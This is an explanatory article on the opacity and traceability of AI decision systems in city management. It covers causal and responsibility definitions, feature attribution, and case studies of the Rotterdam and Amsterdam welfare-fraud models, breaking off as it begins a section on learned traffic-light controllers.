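# Opacity of AI decision systems in city management, and whether their decisions can be traced to causes

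## What it means to trace a city's automated decision to its cause

City governments use software to decide, or help decide, how long a traffic light stays green, which road a gritting lorry treats first, where a repair crew digs and whose benefit claim an official checks. An AI decision system consists of software that relies on a learned model or an optimiser, together with its data, its settings and the people who use it. The system is opaque if people entitled to know why it produced a result cannot find out. A decision is traceable if someone can use existing records to follow it back to what produced it.

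Most of this software does routine work. Jieutsa, in *The status quo*, reviewed 77 documents and interviewed 13 municipal politicians and managers to find out what cities in Quebec had installed. One product finds cracks and potholes in pictures from cameras on municipal vehicles, and another forecasts drinking water consumption. One system combines weather data with predictive models to plan winter routes and the spreading of grit, and another retimes traffic lights using GPS data. Chatbots answer residents' questions. Jieutsa also found that the cities depend heavily on outside companies for these systems. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, cite figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that 67% of its members use AI to improve public services and 30% use it in making policy. Those figures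 count countries, so they give little idea of how much any one city relies on AI.

A written rule and a learned model can do the same job, but the written rule's decisions are easier to trace. If an engineer programs a drainage pump to start when the water reaches 40 centimetres, anyone can read that rule, ask the engineer why 40, and check whether the pump followed it. A learned model gets its rule from training, not from a person writing it. Engineers collect past examples (rainfall, water levels, what happened next), choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and choose an objective, which is the quantity that training should minimise or maximise, such as the average error of a forecast. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers until the objective stops improving. The resulting forecaster is a long list of numbers, and no single number is the reason for a forecast. With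 an optimiser, people write down the goal and the constraints, and the program searches through possible plans for the one that scores best. The goal is easy to read, but it may still be hard to see why one plan scored better than a million others.

### Why city systems are opaque

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separated three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, a lack of technical skill among the people looking, and the way machine learning itself works at the scale where it becomes useful. A court order or a contract clause can end secrecy, and a city that lacks skill can hire it, but neither remedy does much about the third form. An expert with full access to the code and to every number in a large model may still be unable to explain why it produced one output and not another.

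Burrell's account covers one system at a time. City systems feed one another, which adds a source of opacity even when every component is open and well understood. Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, illustrate this with an invented accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a busy crossing. The car's driver-assistance system should have braked, but its object-recognition model detected neither the pedestrian nor the red signal. The model, supplied by a second company, was seven months out of date and weak in poor light. The light was poor because a third company's street lamps had dimmed to save electricity. They had dimmed because a fourth company's mapping service reported that the street was empty, although footage from the car shows it was busy. The mapping error therefore contributed to the car's recognition failure, and none of the four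 firms could have reconstructed the sequence from its own records alone. The investigator can trace this much because the firms kept logs and the carmaker's contracts required its suppliers to do the same.

Real suppliers may have no such contracts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a risk can arise from the way several firms' technologies interact, rather than from any one firm's isolated decision, and can stay hidden until the system is in use. Interaction also worsens the forms of opacity that Burrell described. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), every organisational boundary brings its own trade secrets and gaps in documentation. Each firm also tends to answer only for its own component, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes. This is a version of what *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), following the philosopher Helen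 Nissenbaum, calls the problem of many hands.

### Four levels of cause

A smaller invented case shows what a complete trace would have to contain. A city uses an electric pump to keep a road underpass dry. A sensor measures the water level, a weather service supplies rainfall data, and a learned model uses both to forecast the water level an hour ahead. The pump starts if the forecast passes 40 centimetres. One August night, a cloudburst fills the underpass, and the trace has to explain why the pump did not start.

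| Level | Why the pump did not start | What would have started it | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Leaves had clogged the sensor, which kept reporting 5 centimetres | A clean sensor | Sensor log, maintenance sheets |
| Model | From a low reading and heavy rain, the model forecast 25 centimetres | A model that gave the rainfall more weight | The stored forecast and the model version that produced it |
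| Design | The vendor trained the model to minimise its average error over a year, in which cloudbursts hardly count | An objective with a heavy penalty for missed floods | Training data, objective, test reports |
| Authority | The drainage department had ended the night shift, so nobody was there to start the pump by hand | An operator on duty | Contract, staffing decision, minutes |

Every row is true, and any one of the changes would have kept the road dry, but each row leads an inquiry to different people and different repairs. An inquiry that stops at the sensor ends with a cleaning rota, while one that continues to the design may end with a new model. A department head has to explain something only if the inquiry reaches the level of authority, so an organisation that investigates itself has some interest in stopping early.

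Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, argues that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar definition from legal and policy work. Under that definition, traceability is the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and to link the outcome to design choices, uses of data and responsible parties. Machines can write the records for the table's upper rows, but those for the lower rows exist only if people wrote down what they chose and why.

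### The but-for test and its repair

Each row of the table rests on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. Lawyers call this reasoning the but-for test. Halpern (2015) writes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that A is a cause of B if "but for A, B would not have occurred". The test works for the flood and identifies four causes, which is not a flaw, since an event can have several causes. In one of Halpern's examples, a forest burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match, so both events are causes.

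The but-for test runs into trouble with redundancy. Suppose the city responds to the flood by scrapping the forecast and installing three sensors, any one of which starts the pump when it reads high. In the next storm, all three read high and the pump starts. If any one of them had not read high, the other two would still have started the pump. By the but-for test, then, none of the three readings caused the pump to start, even though nothing else did. Engineers build in redundancy wherever a failure would be serious, so this situation is common in cities.

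Researchers still run into cases where either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes a measure of how far one agent's movement restricts the moves open to another. When two agents accelerate from either side towards a third that is standing still, each scores zero for trapping it, because the other would have hit it anyway. The paper treats this as a limit of measuring individual responsibility and refers such cases to theories of group responsibility.

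In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl fix the test by relaxing it. They define the actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular outcome rather than a general tendency such as smoking causing cancer. An event counts as a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, that is, with some of the other circumstances set differently. If B and C read low, the pump starts when A reads high and stays off when A reads low. A's reading was therefore a cause, and by the same argument so were B's and C's.

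Without some limit, the relaxed test counts too many things as causes. Halpern and Pearl give the example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns the house down, but fire B would have done so a little later. If nobody had started fire A, the destruction of the house would have depended on fire B, yet nobody would call fire B the cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow only contingencies that do not interfere with the process that actually occurred. The same reasoning applies to the pump. If sensor A's signal arrived two seconds before the others and switched the motor on, the pump was already running when B and C reported, and only A's reading was a cause. An investigator can tell whether this happened only if the log's time-stamps are fine enough to show the order of the signals.

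Calling all three readings causes still puts them on a level with a single reading that settled the matter alone. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade causes by how close each one came to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. The degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1),

and anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five supporters would have to switch, making it 6 to 5, before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive. So k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 win k is 0, and each of the six scores 1. For the pump, two other sensors would have to read low before A's reading mattered, so k is 2 and each sensor scores 1/3.

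The score depends on the wiring as well as the readings. If the controller requires two high readings out of three, to guard against false alarms, only one other sensor has to change before A becomes decisive, so each reading scores 1/2. If it requires all three, each reading scores 1. The water and the sensor readings are the same in every version. When the original wiring fails to start the pump because all three sensors read low, each low reading is a but-for cause and scores 1, since a single high reading would have started the pump.

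The eleven voters' scores of 1/6 each add up to nearly two, so they are not shares, and nobody should use them to divide a compensation bill. Chockler and Halpern also use the scores to measure fault tolerance, so a low score is not a sign that something went wrong. If each sensor scores 1/3, the pump would have started even if any two of them had failed.

Philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on a definition of actual cause. Halpern's 2015 revision lets an investigator hold other circumstances at their actual values but not change them. Under that version, the three high readings are the cause only together, and each alone is "part of a cause". *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) defends a rival definition, partly with a voting example in which every vote is a cause under Halpern's version, although Halpern himself intuitively picks out only two. Halpern concedes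 that there is no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right.

For a city inquiry, the choice among these definitions will probably matter less than the choice of causal model, meaning the variables and the equations that link them. Every verdict about causes is relative to a model, and Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that two closely related models can lead to opposite verdicts. They regard this as a virtue because it shifts the argument to which model better describes the events. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives a simple example: if no variable stands for smoking, smoking can't be found to be a cause of Sam's lung cancer. Similarly, an analysis of the flood that has variables for readings and forecasts but none for staffing can't identify the drainage department as a cause. Whoever chooses the variables therefore determines which of the four levels can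 appear in the answer.

### Blame, liability and accountability

A clogged sensor can have a degree of responsibility of 1, so the score does not measure fault. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, based on what a person knew before acting. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by the probability they gave each one. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one rifle, nobody knows which, holds live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have blame of 1/10.

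Suppose the manager who ended the night shift thought the pump had a 1 in 20 chance of failing in the next big storm. Her responsibility is 1 if the pump fails, because an operator would have prevented the flood, and 0 if it works, because there is no flood. Her degree of blame is therefore 1/20. But Chockler and Halpern observe that a court may care more about what a person should have known, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for a well-documented risk. If a test report the manager never opened gave the chance of failure as 1 in 4, her blame by that standard rises to 1/4. By design, the calculation leaves out her intentions and the alternatives open to her, so it cannot settle whether she acted wrongly. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody had the knowledge or control that blame requires.

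A person or organization is legally liable when they can be ordered to pay compensation or a penalty. A statute or contract can make them liable even if they did nothing careless, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. A claimant often has to prove causation, and usually other things as well.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who often obtain redress although in many countries they cannot formally punish anyone. By this definition, a drainage department that posts its sensor logs on a website is transparent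 but not yet accountable. It becomes accountable when a particular body can summon it and question it about the logs, and it may face consequences for its answers.

Software can appear in a causal account of the flood, but it cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense. *No One to Blame* points out that sanctions presuppose a moral capacity that AI systems do not have. The account therefore has to come from someone with authority over the system. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) examines a proposal from computer science to produce accountability through formal causal models. Bovens's definition limits what this proposal can achieve, because a causal model can give a forum something to ask about but does not supply the forum.

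### Explaining a model and tracing a decision

Much technical work on opacity tries to explain models by showing how their outputs depend on their inputs. One family of methods, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the output. For the flood, such a method might show that the low sensor reading lowered the forecast by 20 centimetres. An engineer could use that, but it covers only one row of the table and cannot show that the reading was false or that someone had ended the night shift. Halpern and Pearl also treat an explanation as an addition to what a person already knows, so the technician who pulled the leaves out of the sensor needs a different explanation from the driver whose car is under water.

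A city can understand how a system works without being able to trace its decisions, and the reverse is also possible. The old rule, which started the pump at 40 centimetres, is easy to understand, but if nobody kept the readings, nobody can trace why the pump stayed off on a given night. An auditor, on the other hand, may trace a decision to a particular model version, a vendor's objective and an official's signature without understanding how the model works. Norval and colleagues argue that, for legal purposes, knowing which organisations took part, what happened to the data and what risks came with using the system often matters more than having the code. They propose recording what data passes from each system to the next, how each system processes it and who is involved, a practice they call decision provenance. Even if the record shows only that one organisation bought a prediction from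 a second and passed the result to a third, an investigator knows where to look next.

Small devices have little capacity to spare for such records, and the records can themselves become a form of surveillance. The hardest obstacle may be that an organisation that keeps them is also collecting evidence for others to use against it, which gives the people best placed to keep good records a reason not to.

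A complete record also does not justify the decision it documents. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) starts from an international software standard, which defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between things such as requirements, system elements and tests. The paper argues that the traced record cannot settle whether the reasons it contains were good. A complete trail from the flooded underpass to the manager's signature would show that she ended the night shift and what she had read beforehand. The council would still have to debate whether the saved wages were worth the risk.

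## Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Outsiders seldom get the records they would need to trace a system's decisions to their causes, but Rotterdam and Amsterdam are exceptions. Both cities built models to select welfare recipients and applicants whose claims officials should check, and both later gave journalists access to much of what they had on file. Hardly anyone could have read Rotterdam's model, while Amsterdam built one that people could read, so comparing them gives some idea of how much readability helps.

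### How Rotterdam picked people

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare from the city, far more than its officials can interview in a year. Until 2021 the city chose some of them at random and some through studies of a particular theme. From 2017 it chose others with a model that gave every recipient a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials called in roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some had to hand over bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. Small errors led to reduced benefits or large repayment demands. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the council, however, the mayor and aldermen describe the procedure as a periodic conversation that mostly turns up mistakes. They distinguish it from fraud investigations, for which they say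 the city has never used an algorithm.

The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, was a gradient boosting machine, which is made up of decision trees. Each tree sorts a person by a short series of questions, such as whether the person is a woman or has lived at the same address for more than a certain number of days, and ends in a number. Training builds the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, and it calculated a person's score by adding up the 500 numbers and rescaling the total. A single tree is easy to follow, but the full model is hard to follow because the effect of one answer depends on the other answers, across as many as 4,500 questions.

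Those questions used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch, past appointments with the welfare office and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance.

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an examination of the version of the model that Rotterdam had used in 2020 and 2021. The project involved more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam granted this much access (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the city first sent the code that trained the model, a list of inputs with their relative importance, performance reports and a handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022 it agreed to hand over the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts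 of each input's distribution instead. In the code behind the charts, the journalists found the real rows of data, without names or phone numbers. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked them to delete the rows, but they decided to wait until after publication. Much of what they found depends on those rows, because it is much harder to learn whom a model picks without realistic data to run through it.

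### Changing one attribute at a time

Braun and colleagues examined each input to the model in two ways. They checked whether people with a given characteristic scored higher, which they could do by comparing, for example, the women in the data with the men. They also applied the but-for test to everyone in the data to see whether the characteristic itself raised the score. They made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, left everything else unchanged, and scored both.

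The two answers often differed. Parents were in the tenth with the highest risk scores nearly 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict, but when the journalists changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other things that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. By contrast, women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real data and almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, so something else about these women, perhaps better Dutch, had been lowering their scores. Braun and colleagues found that even this small gap of 0.02 made women about 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the top tenth.

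Age had the largest effect of any input. Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with young people scoring highest. Around 20 inputs concerned language, and when the journalists changed all of those on Dutch proficiency from strong to poor, people became about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. In the most extreme comparison, the journalists gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother and then that of a single Dutch man. People were more than five times as likely to be flagged with the first profile.

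Changing inputs by hand can produce impossible profiles, such as a childless parent. The journalists found more than 130 rules linking one input to another and changed the linked inputs together, although some odd combinations probably remained. A larger limitation is that they never got the outcome labels ("yes fraud" and "no fraud"). Without these, they could show that the model scored women higher than otherwise identical men, but not whether it was wrong about women more often.

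The journalists also could not trace any actual invitation to its cause. Officials invited people by the rank of their scores, so whether a woman would still have been invited if she had passed her Dutch test depends on everyone else's scores that year. To estimate where an invented person would have ranked, the journalists drew 30,000 random scores from a bell curve with the mean and spread that the city gave them. Answering the question for a real recipient would require the actual list of scores.

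### Accuracy, training data and the court of audit

According to Rotterdam's internal reports, the model performed 50 percent better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". The city disagrees and points out in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) that between 2018 and 2021, people selected by the model had their benefits stopped or had to repay money more often than people selected at random. Both views can be right. In a random sample, the city found some irregularity in about 21 percent of cases. If the model performed 50 percent better on the same population, it would have been right about roughly 32 of every 100 people it selected, and the other 68 would have been investigated needlessly.

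Some of the model's weakness comes from its training data. About half the people in it had a recorded irregularity, compared with 21 percent in the random sample, because the city had assembled it partly from anonymous tips and sweeps of particular groups. If tips uncover more fraud than sweeps do, and tipsters name women more often, a model will learn to associate women with fraud even if women and men commit it at the same rate. Braun and colleagues offer this as a possibility, but they did not know which groups such selection had affected. The data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Age, the input that moved scores most, therefore had very little evidence behind it for young people, where it did the most harm.

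Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. In April 2021, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report by the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that responsibility for the fraud model was badly organised, that nobody could retrace the city's choices on ethical questions, and that low literacy, one of the inputs, could act as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Recipients had no way to find out what part the algorithm had played in their invitation to an interview. The city says interviewers do not know how a person came to be selected. This protects recipients from an interviewer's suspicion, but it also means that the only official they meet cannot explain why they were selected.

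Accenture's share is harder to establish because Braun and colleagues do not say which design choices were the firm's and which were the city's. The city made a new model for each round, but the 2020–2021 version kept about 70 percent of the 2017–2018 version's inputs, so decisions made with Accenture at the outset may well have carried over.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Rotterdam's list of important inputs shows that age counted most across the whole population, but it does not explain why a particular woman scored 0.6. Feature attribution is meant to explain individual scores like hers. The best-known method uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought the rule into wide use in machine learning under the name SHAP.

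Call the set of all n inputs N. For any group of inputs S, let v(S) be the model's score when the inputs in S have the person's own values and the rest have some reference value. The share of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in score when i joins the group, and the first is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In plainer terms: switch the inputs from reference to actual values one at a time, note how far the score moves when i's turn comes, and average over every possible order.

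Take an invented model with two inputs.

| Passed the Dutch test | Money problems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.40 |
| No | No | 0.46 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.44 |
| No | Yes | 0.60 |

A woman who has not passed the language test and has money problems scores 0.60, which is 0.20 more than someone with neither difficulty. If language is counted first, it adds 0.06 and money then adds 0.14. If money is counted first, it adds 0.04 and language then adds 0.16. Averaging over the two orders gives language 0.11 and money 0.09. Shapley's rule guarantees that these shares add up to the full 0.20.

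If the city investigates anyone who scores 0.45 or more, the woman would have avoided investigation by passing her language test, which would have lowered her score from 0.60 to 0.44. Clearing her debts instead would have lowered it to 0.46, and she would still have been investigated. Yet the Shapley shares for language and debt are nearly equal. Subtracting the language share of 0.11 from her score gives 0.49, which wrongly implies that she would have been investigated even if she had passed the test. The shares are calculated correctly, but they don't measure how her score would change if one factor were different, which is what she probably wants to know.

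The shares also depend on the reference. If the same woman is compared with a recipient who also has money problems, which is not unusual on welfare, the difference to divide is 0.60 minus 0.44, or 0.16. All of it goes to language and none to money, even though the woman and the model are the same as before. With 315 inputs there are more such choices to make, and an exact calculation by the formula would need 2³¹⁴ groups for each input, though faster methods exist for trees. The credit for language would also be split among many overlapping inputs, so each might look minor. The journalists avoided that by changing related inputs together.

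Other attribution methods use different rules. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six methods and found that they often produced conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the methods.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) studied methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the full difference from the reference, and for which the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. They proved that if the family of possible models is rich enough, such a method can do no better than random guessing at telling whether a small change in an input would raise or lower the score. The theorem limits what the shares can guarantee across the whole family of models, so some SHAP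 charts may still be useful. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. Braun and colleagues did more or less this in Rotterdam, and it is probably a better method than SHAP for an auditor who has the model file.

A large share attributed to language shows only that the model's output varied with the language field. It does not show that people with poor Dutch commit fraud more often, since a skewed choice of whom to investigate could have produced the same pattern. It also does not show that the field was correct. Rotterdam recorded the language of many recipients as "0" and admitted that it did not know what the code meant. Those recipients were over-represented in the high-risk group.

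### Smart Check, the model Amsterdam could read

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the Dutch child benefits scandal broke. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reconstructs what followed. Smart Check screened new applications rather than people already on welfare, and was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which applications an investigator should review. The city hoped to flag fewer people and to be right about more of them.

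For this it chose an explainable boosting machine, which has the form

s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅).

Each x is one input, and each f is a curve that converts that input's value into a number of points. Developers can also add terms for chosen pairs of inputs. Training still uses small trees, but each tree is built on only one input, so all the trees for assets, for example, combine into one curve that fits on a page. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the total s into a score between 0 and 1. Amsterdam sent applications for investigation if they scored above 0.56, which corresponds to a total of about 0.24.

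An applicant's result can then be worked out by hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value β₀ is −0.30, that earlier benefits add 0.35, the number of registered addresses adds 0.25 and assets add 0.10, and that the other twelve inputs add nothing. The total is 0.40 and the score is 0.60, so the application goes to an investigator. If the address history had added nothing, the total would have been 0.15 and the score 0.54, and the application would not have gone to an investigator. No separate explanation method is needed. In a model without pair terms, each input's Shapley share of the total equals the height of its curve, measured from the curve's average.

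The three inputs in the example are among the 15 that Smart Check actually used. None of the 15 was gender, nationality or age, and the developers also tried to avoid stand-ins for these, such as postcodes. An earlier list included age, but the city dropped it after objections from its Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the Participation Council still asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and in spring 2023 it entered Smart Check in a public algorithm register.

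### Bias tests, reweighting and the pilot

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures that show why there was no single answer to whether the original model was biased.

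| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, since their flags were more often mistaken. No imperfect model can treat groups equally on every measure of this kind when the groups differ in how often their applications have problems. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row, reasoning that the harm lay in investigating people without cause and that this burden should fall evenly. The original model failed by that standard. It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent more often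 than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. They did the opposite among applicants whose cases had not deserved it. After retraining, the difference by nationality almost vanished on the test data. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not looked at parents.

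Nationality was never an input, but it had now helped determine the shape of the curves. Someone who read all 15 curves would see exactly how many points an address was worth, but not that nationality had been used in setting them, which is documented in the development records.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications from June to August 2023. In internal tests, the model had appeared 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

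Lighthouse Reports found the decline hard to attribute. The model probably flagged too many people because its 0.56 threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in ordinary practice. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the low threshold does not explain the reversed bias. If the city deployed the same model that it had tested, the curves were identical both times, and at least part of the cause must lie elsewhere. The applicants may have been different, or investigators may have judged them differently. A flag counted as "wrong" if an investigator found it unjustified, and the city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. Chance may also have played a part, since 1,600 applications divide into fairly small groups.

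An additive model should make some of this checkable, because one could average each curve's points for each group in both periods and see which inputs' averages had changed. But that requires applicants' individual records, which data protection law prevented the city from sharing. Amsterdam instead ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. Lighthouse Reports thinks this arrangement could serve as a template for other audits. In doing so, however, the city could not reproduce its split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model did not match those in its published bias report. Accounts of the pilot also differ. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers, leaving nothing to compare it with.

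In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the Smart Check pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The project's manager had wanted another year of testing. The city roughly estimated that Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

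### Should a readable model replace the explanation?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for building models like Amsterdam's in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an after-the-fact explanation cannot be entirely faithful to a complex model, because an explanation that was could replace the model. She also argues that complexity usually adds little accuracy when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. In her example, a list of three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

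The Rotterdam case fits her argument well. Despite its many trees and inputs, the model was only modestly better than random selection, and journalists needed most of two years to obtain it and find out how it treated people. Comparing it with Amsterdam's model can't establish whether simpler models are less accurate, though, because Rotterdam scored existing recipients, Amsterdam scored new applicants, and the two models used different labels.

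Dutch reviewers largely came to agree with Rudin. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports the advice of an independent commission that the non-profit Algorithm Audit convened on the Rotterdam case. The commission would allow profiling under strict conditions but concluded that training methods as complex as Rotterdam's cannot meet the duty to explain. It also judged missed appointments and age to be acceptable inputs, but rejected postcode, gender, number of children and "professional appearance". An attribution method could not have produced these judgments, because they depend on what the commission thought fair.

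One reply to Rudin is that people may not make good use of a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), volunteers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple, transparent model predicted its output better than the others but were worse at noticing its serious mistakes, apparently because they had too much detail to take in.

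*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses Dutch welfare as its case and argues that research on explanation rarely considers the social and institutional setting in which a model operates. Amsterdam's experience supports this argument, because officials could read everything in the model and still could not say why the pilot had gone wrong. This doesn't refute Rudin, who never claimed that a readable model would be fair or useful. Amsterdam's design is plainly better than a SHAP chart of Rotterdam's model for an applicant who wants to know why she was flagged, but the city had to look beyond the model to explain the pilot's failure.

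### How far each trace got, and what followed

| Level | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Partly: journalists saw the training rows, but not the records and rankings behind actual invitations | Partly: all 15 inputs are known, but applicants' records stayed with the city |
| Model | Reached by experiment: the effect of changing an input is measurable, though it varies from person to person | Reached exactly: anyone with an applicant's data can add up the score |
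| Design | Partly: code and data selection are visible, the reasons for many choices are not | Mostly: the city recorded its fairness measure and reweighting, with reasons, but could not fully reproduce its own tests |
| Authority | Partly: the department is known, but the court of audit found no one with overall responsibility for algorithms | Reached: a named alderman answered to the council for ending the pilot |

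Rotterdam put its model on hold in 2021, well before the journalists published, and started work on a replacement at the end of that year. The plans seem to respond to each criticism. The city's data scientists would use "glass box" methods, so that the city could explain an individual's score, and would train the model only on people selected at random. They would discard any input whose correlation with a protected characteristic reached 0.3. The plan also assigned responsibilities, from the director who owned the process to the team leader responsible for training. Gemeente Rotterdam asserts that a model trained on randomly selected cases is "by definition" more effective than random selection, but this does not follow, because patterns learned from old cases may not hold for new ones.

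The city stopped developing the new system before anyone found out. Its September 2023 letter describes development as "paused", but also quotes a newspaper report that the city was calling the system off. The letter adds that no outside firm had taken part. The court of audit returned to the subject in 2024 and was milder but still critical. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* reports that the court found more than 60 possibly risky algorithms in the city, while the municipal register listed 20. The court called internal supervision weak and objected that civil servants were settling ethical questions that belonged to politicians. Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) cites the court's advice among its reasons for revising the rules on AI that October.

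Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. According to the city's own figures from the Smart Check tests, they too wrongly flag some groups more than others, in their case women and Dutch nationals. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

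## Traffic lights run by a learned controller

A traffic light controller makes thousands of decisions a day about whoever happens to be at the junction. Unlike a welfare office's decisions, these don't concern a named person with a case file. Hardly any of them matters on its own, and nobody appeals against them. Over a year, though, they add up to longer waits on some streets than on others, and occasionally a single decision does matter, for instance when it leaves an ambulance stuck behind a queue.

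### From fixed plans to learned policies

Traffic engineers group the movements through a junction into phases, which are sets of movements that can safely have a green light together, such as cars going straight on from the north and from the south. They use past traffic counts to work out a fixed plan, which sets the length of each phase, the order of the phases, and the delay between a neighbouring junction's green light and this one's, so that drivers meet a run of green lights. Anyone with the plan and a clock can look up why a light was red at 8.15. But plans go out of date, and cities often retime their signals only every three to five years, at a cost of $3,000 to $5,000 a junction, according to Miovision (2026), a Canadian company that sells software for the job.

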